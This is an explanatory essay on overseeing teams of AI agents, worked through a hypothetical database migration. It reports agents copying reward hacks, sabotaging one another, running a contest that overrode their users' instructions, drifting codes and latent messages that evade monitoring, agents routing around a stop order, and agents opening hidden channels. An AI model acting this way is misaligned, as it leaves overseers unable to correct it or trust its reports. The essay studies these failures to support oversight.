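| Report | Independent check | What the person still has to take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| "The copy matches." | A separate program compares all the records. | That the program compares the right things |
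| "The backup is complete." | Someone restores part of it on a spare server. | That the rest would restore too |
| "No other disk has room." | The operating system lists the free space. | Very little |
| "I tried everything to save the backup." | A log shows the commands Helper A ran. | That it didn't pass over a better solution |

The last claim is the hardest to check because it concerns effort. A log can show that Helper A made three attempts, but not whether it could have come up with a fourth. Anthropic's teams often have a second agent check the first one's work, which should catch many ordinary mistakes. But if the second agent runs on the same model, it might miss the same solution or be just as unlikely to look for it.

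If an agent objects to a step, an open refusal is more useful to the person than poor work that looks like an honest attempt. A team can allow for refusals by including "declined" as a separate status in its reports, alongside "done", "failed" and "unknown". If Helper A declines a step and gives its reason, the person can change the instruction or give the work to someone else before the switch-over is due. An agent that hides its reluctance could still report "failed", so the label helps only with agents that are willing to use it.

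## How can agents' own conventions weaken human oversight?

Labels such as "done" and "declined" help the person overseeing a team only while the agents use them the way that person understands them. Agents that work together for hours may start to use a label differently. They may also copy a teammate's bad habit, settle a dispute without asking anyone, or exchange messages where nobody checks. The work can still run smoothly, so a person who judges the team by how well it coordinates may not notice any of this.

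### A code that changes its meaning

Suppose the database team agrees at 10 p.m. that "B-OK" means "the backup is complete and its size is right", but by 2:45 a.m. the agents are using it to mean something else.

| Time | What happens | What "B-OK" now means to the agents |
|---|---|---|
| 22:00 | The person and the agents agree on the code. | The backup is complete and its size is right. |
| 23:30 | Helper A finishes backing up one table and posts "B-OK". The lead agent tells it to go on. | The latest table is safely in the file. |
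| 01:00 | The disk fills up. Helper A posts "B-OK 97", because the 97 per cent it has written is sound. | What is in the file so far is sound. |
| 02:45 | The lead agent writes to the person, "B-OK, copy OK. Switch?" | Nobody has reported a fault in the backup file. |

The person remembers the definition from ten o'clock and approves the switch-over. No agent lied, and each new use of the code was close to the previous one. The lead agent's replies confirmed each use, much as a matcher's correct choice confirms a shorter name in a reference game. The person took no part in those exchanges, so had no chance to object. A program that watched for new abbreviations would have missed the change, because only the meaning of an existing code had changed.

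So far, this kind of drift is more a prediction than an observation. Reid and colleagues list it among the risks of agent teams. They also warn that some oversight techniques depend on properties of current models that may not last. One such property could be that agents write to one another in plain English.

Vaduguru and colleagues found that a model's messages became shorter when they trained it with rewards for brevity as well as success. Developers now train some models to work as helpers under a lead agent. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson expects this training to favour efficient messages when it limits the agents' text or turns, and thinks people may find them harder to read and monitor.

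### Messages without words

Agents can also communicate without producing any text. When a language model writes a message, it turns its internal calculations into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the receiving model turns the tokens back into calculations of its own. In *latent communication*, the sender passes some of its internal numbers directly to the receiver. Liu (2026), in *Beyond Tokens*, reviews 18 works on such methods, which mostly pass on one of three things:

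- *Embeddings* are the lists of numbers by which a model represents tokens when it starts to process them.
- *Hidden states* are the lists of numbers that come out of one of the model's layers, and they reflect part of its processing of the text.
- A *KV-cache* is the stored result of processing a whole text. A receiver that gets it can carry on as if it had read the text itself.

Suppose Helper A's model gives a probability of 0.6 to "complete" and 0.4 to "partial" as the next word in its report. In ordinary text, it has to choose one. A method called CIPHER would instead send the weighted average

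v = 0.6 × e(complete) + 0.4 × e(partial)

where e(x) is the embedding of the word x. The lead agent receives both possibilities and their weights. The person who opens the log finds a list of numbers, often several thousand of them.

Liu calculates that one token carries at most 15 to 17 bits of information, while a single hidden state has a raw capacity of more than 40,000 bits. The comparison exaggerates the benefit, because a message can contain many tokens and much of the raw capacity may be useless to the receiver. Text can also express uncertainty, and Helper A could write, "I'm about 60 per cent sure the backup is complete." Latent messages can save time, since the sender doesn't have to write out text and the receiver doesn't have to process it again. But Liu warns against ranking the methods by their reported gains, because the studies used different models, hardware and baselines.

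These channels work in research systems. They require access to the inside of both models, and usually models of similar design, so a company that only exchanges text with a commercial model can't set one up itself. It is still uncertain whether they will spread to teams that do consequential work.

### Keeping messages readable

A team could respond to unreadable messages in several ways. The table applies four of them to the "B-OK" example.

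| Remedy | Effect in the example | What it could miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Require ordinary language | Helper A writes, "97 per cent of the backup is in the file, and the disk is full." | Ordinary words can drift too, for instance if "complete" comes to mean "complete so far". | Longer messages |
| Keep a glossary that only people may change | The lead agent can look up "B-OK" and question "B-OK 97". | An agent may use a listed code in a new sense. | Agents must wait for a new term or write around it. |
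| Translate messages for the person | Another model rewrites the log in plain English. | The translator may rely on the old definition and write, "The backup is complete." | A second model to run and check |
| Test whether an outsider can predict the next action from the log | Someone new to the job reads the log and says what the lead agent will do. | The outsider may be right for the wrong reason. | A person's time |

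Software can make the glossary stricter by checking the facts behind a code. For example, it could reject "B-OK" unless the backup file has the expected size. Of the four options, this seems to offer the database team the most benefit for the effort, because the team needs few codes and a program can measure most of what they stand for. A developer would have to write each check and identify the right thing to measure.

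Translation is the only one of these remedies that lets people read latent messages while the agents keep using them. A team could test a translation by giving it to the receiving agent in place of the original. If Helper A's numbers make the lead agent wait but the English version makes it go ahead, the translation has left out something important. The test requires running the receiver twice, and a translator could pass it on a hundred routine messages and still fail on an unusual one.

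The prediction test measures how much a person can learn from the log, but the tester has to choose the questions carefully. An outsider reading the log at a quarter to three could correctly predict that the lead agent will switch the applications once it has approval, while wrongly believing that a full backup exists. The tester should also ask, "If the switch fails, what can the team restore?" A high score is also weak evidence that the person understood the log if most of the actions were as easy to guess as "copy the next table".

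A company can impose any of these rules on its own agents. Reid and colleagues point out that when agents from several organisations share a platform, the organisations have to agree on the rules. On the open internet, no central authority can impose them.

According to Liu, the field has in practice settled on using ordinary language for final answers and justifications, and latent messages for intermediate exchanges. Liu thinks latent messages tend to be better when the agents work closely together, their models are compatible, speed is essential and the user doesn't need to see the message. This view has some merit, because people already can't read what happens inside a single model, and few would read every message between two agents.

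The objection is that someone has to decide in advance which messages the user won't need. Helper A's intermediate message about the full disk passes between two agents that work closely together, but it is the one the user most needs. If the agents exchange it as numbers, the user has only the lead agent's final report and nothing readable to check it against. Anderson's point about training strengthens the objection, because pressure for efficiency could lead agents to put more and more of their conversation into numbers.

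The team could limit the damage by using latent messages only for work that a program checks independently, such as comparing records. Agents would have to report in words any failure, change of plan or fact that an approval depends on. But this still relies on the agents to recognise which messages matter.

### Copying a teammate's cheat

A team can write in clear English and still adopt a bad habit such as reward hacking, which means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in how the work is graded. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied how this happens in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents.

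The agents had to solve programming problems, but one of the tests for their code was wrong, so correct code failed it. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy that test. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail, or report the faulty test. Agents in a team could also open a shared record of what their teammates had submitted and whether the system had accepted it.

Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work. The effect depended on the model. A single accepted cheat raised the rate from 9 to 86 per cent for GPT-4.1 and from 17 to 58 per cent for GPT-5.6 Terra. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

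Vaid traced the first cheat largely to one statement in the instructions, that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. Agents who worked alone with that statement and an empty record, and so had no earlier cheating to copy, cheated in 30 of 68 cases. Team members who had an empty record but not the statement cheated in 4 of 68.

Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents. In each network, Vaid planted one agent that always cheated and 64 that were always honest. Over five rounds, each agent could see the latest code of six neighbours, with no label showing whether the system had accepted it. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest. This comparison alone doesn't prove that neighbours caused the cheating, but in the smaller experiments Vaid controlled what each agent saw.

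The results leave some doubt about whether the agents learned a norm or just a method. Acceptance mattered, since agents copied the same cheat far more often when the record labelled it as accepted, but many copied it even without that label. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, and 59 of 172 agents still cheated after seeing the rejected code. Correct code kept failing, and they could see from the cheat what would pass. The habit isn't a convention by Lewis's definition, because an agent gains nothing by matching the way its neighbours cheat.

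It is also unclear how far the habit carries over to other work. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat were more likely to cheat on a new problem in the same conversation than agents that had not (70 per cent compared with 32 per cent). But when the agents in the large networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 of them followed the rule.

Suppose the software in the database move accepts a helper's check of a table whenever the log contains the words "contents compared". Helper A writes the words without comparing anything. Helper B sees that the software accepted the check and does the same for the next table. The helpers have learned to get around a safeguard meant to protect the data, and the person sees a column of accepted checks.

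Vaid tested several remedies. The table shows how often agents cheated with and without each one.

| Remedy | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Add a line saying that an audit reversed the acceptance | 96% | 68% |
| Admit in the record that the test is faulty (GPT-4.1) | 86% | 44% |
| Same admission (GPT-5.6 Luna) | 95% | 81% |
| One warning from an honest teammate | 76% | 15% |
| Two warnings from honest teammates | 76% | 3% |

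Warnings worked best before the system had accepted the cheat. Once it had, 82 per cent of agents cheated even after a warning. A team therefore needs agents that speak up early, and people who repair faulty tests instead of only rejecting the work that exploits them. The team could also hide rejected work from other agents, but they couldn't then learn from one another's honest mistakes. Replacing the agents also helped. When fresh agents took over with only their predecessors' notes, 39 per cent cheated on the new problem, close to the 32 per cent among agents that had started with an empty record. But a fresh agent lacks whatever its predecessor learned and didn't write down.

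All the tasks in these experiments were programming problems with a faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them. There is some evidence of a similar effect in other settings. Anthropic set up a simulated consultancy and a software team, in which agents with different roles worked towards a common goal. The groups' solutions were more effective than a single agent's, but less ethical.

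### Truces and contests

Agents that work for different people may get conflicting instructions. Anthropic created such a conflict in August 2026 by telling three copies of the same model to rewrite one program, each in a different programming language. The agents didn't know about each other at first. Each run lasted up to four hours, and each model had 120 runs.

The agents soon assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage one another's work. With Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most runs either ended with one agent locking out the others or never reached a settlement. With Mythos 5, 98 per cent of runs ended in a truce, although in some of these one agent had locked out the others before reversing this.

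Many truces helped oversight because the agents explained the conflict, cleaned up the damage and asked a person to intervene. In several Mythos 5 runs, however, they organised a contest to see which version of the program performed best, and the losers accepted the result and gave up their users' instructions. The agent working in the language Rust had looked for criteria that would seem neutral but probably favour Rust, and in its private reasoning it warned itself not to appear to be "metric shopping".

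Anthropic counted a run as a truce if all the agents agreed to the settlement, whether by standing down or in some other way. The 98 per cent figure therefore shows that Mythos 5 usually reached a truce, but it doesn't measure how often the users kept control of the outcome.

The users should have decided which of the three incompatible instructions to follow, even though the contest was better than sabotage and at least two users were bound to be disappointed. Grosz and Hunsberger's rule that members may change a shared plan only by group decision doesn't help if the agents count only themselves as the group.

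Something similar could happen during the database move. The person has told Helper A to write the full backup to the archive disk, and a colleague has told another agent to clear half of that disk by two o'clock. The agents might agree to back up only the largest tables and clear a quarter of the disk. Both could report that they had kept their agreement, although neither the person nor the colleague got what they asked for.

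The company could treat any agreement that changes a user's instruction as a proposal until that user accepts it. This could delay the work, which might stop at one in the morning until two people wake up. The users could reduce the wait by saying beforehand whose task comes first, which also helped the agents that shared a computing budget in Paliskara and colleagues' experiments.

The acceptance should come from the users themselves. Paliskara and colleagues also saw agents make unsupported claims about other people, so the other agent's message that "your colleague has agreed" isn't enough.

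If the users belong to different companies, there may be nobody with authority over both agents. In *Who governs the swarm?*, Baronchelli (2026) thinks a few platforms will probably each govern their own agents tightly, with nobody able to settle disputes across platforms. Someone harmed by a deal between agents might then have nowhere to complain.

### More rules than anyone can read

Even sensible agreements become a problem when there are too many. Anthropic's *The political economy of multi-agent governance* (2026) lists rule proliferation among five classic ways a group can fail even though each member acts sensibly. The others are overuse of a common resource, coordination failures, information cascades and free riding. Anthropic has seen four of the five in its own teams of agents.

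Rules accumulate easily because each one fixes some problem, and nobody has the job of removing old ones. *Anthropic Wrote 8,500 Rules for Its AI* (Illingworth, 2026) quotes Anthropic's count of the standing instructions it gives its agents, which rose from a few hundred to 8,500 in the year to July 2026. The agents didn't make up these rules themselves, and the total doesn't show how many apply to any one agent or how many contradict each other.

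Wyrework's *Our AI agents' rulebook keeps growing* (2026) uses one company's experience to explain why such rules survive. Rules rarely include the failure they were meant to prevent, so deleting them feels risky. When the company crossed out old rules and noted why, its files became even longer. Wyrework also cites a study of open-source projects in which agents' instruction files more than tripled in length over their lifetime, and older instructions were less likely to disappear.

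Agents could add rules much faster than people do. Suppose the two helpers write down an agreement after every clash, such as "A has the archive disk until one" or "B asks before locking a table". Ten agreements contain 45 pairs that might conflict, and 40 contain 780. By three in the morning, the person might be unable to work out which agreement is stopping the backup from restarting, even though each one made sense when the helpers wrote it.

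To prevent this, the company could require the agents to give a reason for each agreement, and have the agreement expire at the end of the job unless a person renews it. Sometimes a useful rule would lapse and an old mistake would return, and someone would have to spend time reviewing renewals. Anthropic tested remedies from research on human institutions in controlled reproductions of the five failures, and is optimistic that these remedies can help with some of the failures, at least in the short run.

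### Agents that obey one at a time

An agent is *corrigible* if it lets people correct it or shut it down. Anderson reports that Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond have shown that individually corrigible agents can form a group that people can't correct.

Even a sensible convention could weaken human oversight. Suppose the database team has a convention, similar to one in Tambe's helicopter teams, that another agent takes over whenever a teammate drops out.

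1. The person sees that the copy contains corrupted records and tells Helper B to stop copying.
2. Helper B stops immediately.
3. Helper A sees an unfinished task that nobody is working on and takes it over.
4. The person tells Helper A to stop. It does, and the lead agent starts a new helper to finish the job.

Every agent has obeyed every order it received, but the copying continues. A developer who tested each agent separately would have found nothing wrong.

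The person could instead stop the *task*. The software would then prevent any agent from copying until the person lifted the stop. But a mistaken stop would halt everyone, and the team could no longer recover on its own from a crash in that task. Developers would also have to test whole teams, and a team that passes might behave differently after someone adds a helper or a new convention.

Earlier work on single agents suggested that an agent will remain corrigible if it is uncertain about what people want. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop, 2025) uses game theory to model two agents that can always choose to ask a person for supervision. For a case in which one agent is an adversary, the paper derives what the other must believe about the game and about human rationality to remain corrigible. This gives designers a precise condition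 to aim for, but the condition concerns the agent's beliefs, which designers can't directly observe in a language model.

### Talking where nobody is looking

People can't read agents' messages, even in plain English, if they don't know where the agents are writing them. *The Crowd in the Machine* (Simon, 2026) analyses two incidents from that year in which groups of OpenAI's agents had no approved way to communicate and found their own. The agents gave themselves names, developed shared norms for their messages and assigned one another work.

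Simon worked from published accounts, and the investigators behind one of them cautioned that their automated analysis may have overstated how well the agents coordinated. Some agents refused to join in or challenged the others, and the shared conventions sometimes broke down. But several agents invented the same convention without seeing anyone else use it. Closing one channel may therefore not be enough, because similar agents may start another in the same way.

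Simon also distinguishes how well such a group coordinates from whether its beliefs are true and whether it stays within what people have authorised. In one incident, some agents used digital signatures to check who had sent a message, while the group acted on a false belief about how someone would judge its work. Likewise, a signature on Helper A's report would show that Helper A sent it, but not that the backup was complete.

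Giving agents an approved channel reduces their need to find another one and puts their messages where people can read them. But it also makes it easy for a cheat to spread, as in Vaid's shared record. Someone has to monitor the channel, and monitoring each agent separately may not be enough. Anderson cites work by Makins and colleagues showing that such monitoring fails when someone divides a harmful task into harmless-looking parts for different agents. A monitor that reads all the logs together is more likely to notice the harmful task, but it takes more resources as the team grows. Anderson adds that the monitor should be a different model from the agents, ideally from a different family, so that it doesn't share their faults.

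For the database move, the company could list every place the agents can write to and block those the job doesn't require. A program could then report any file it can't match to a step in the plan. It would also report harmless scratch files, and the person would have to decide in the middle of the night whether each one mattered.
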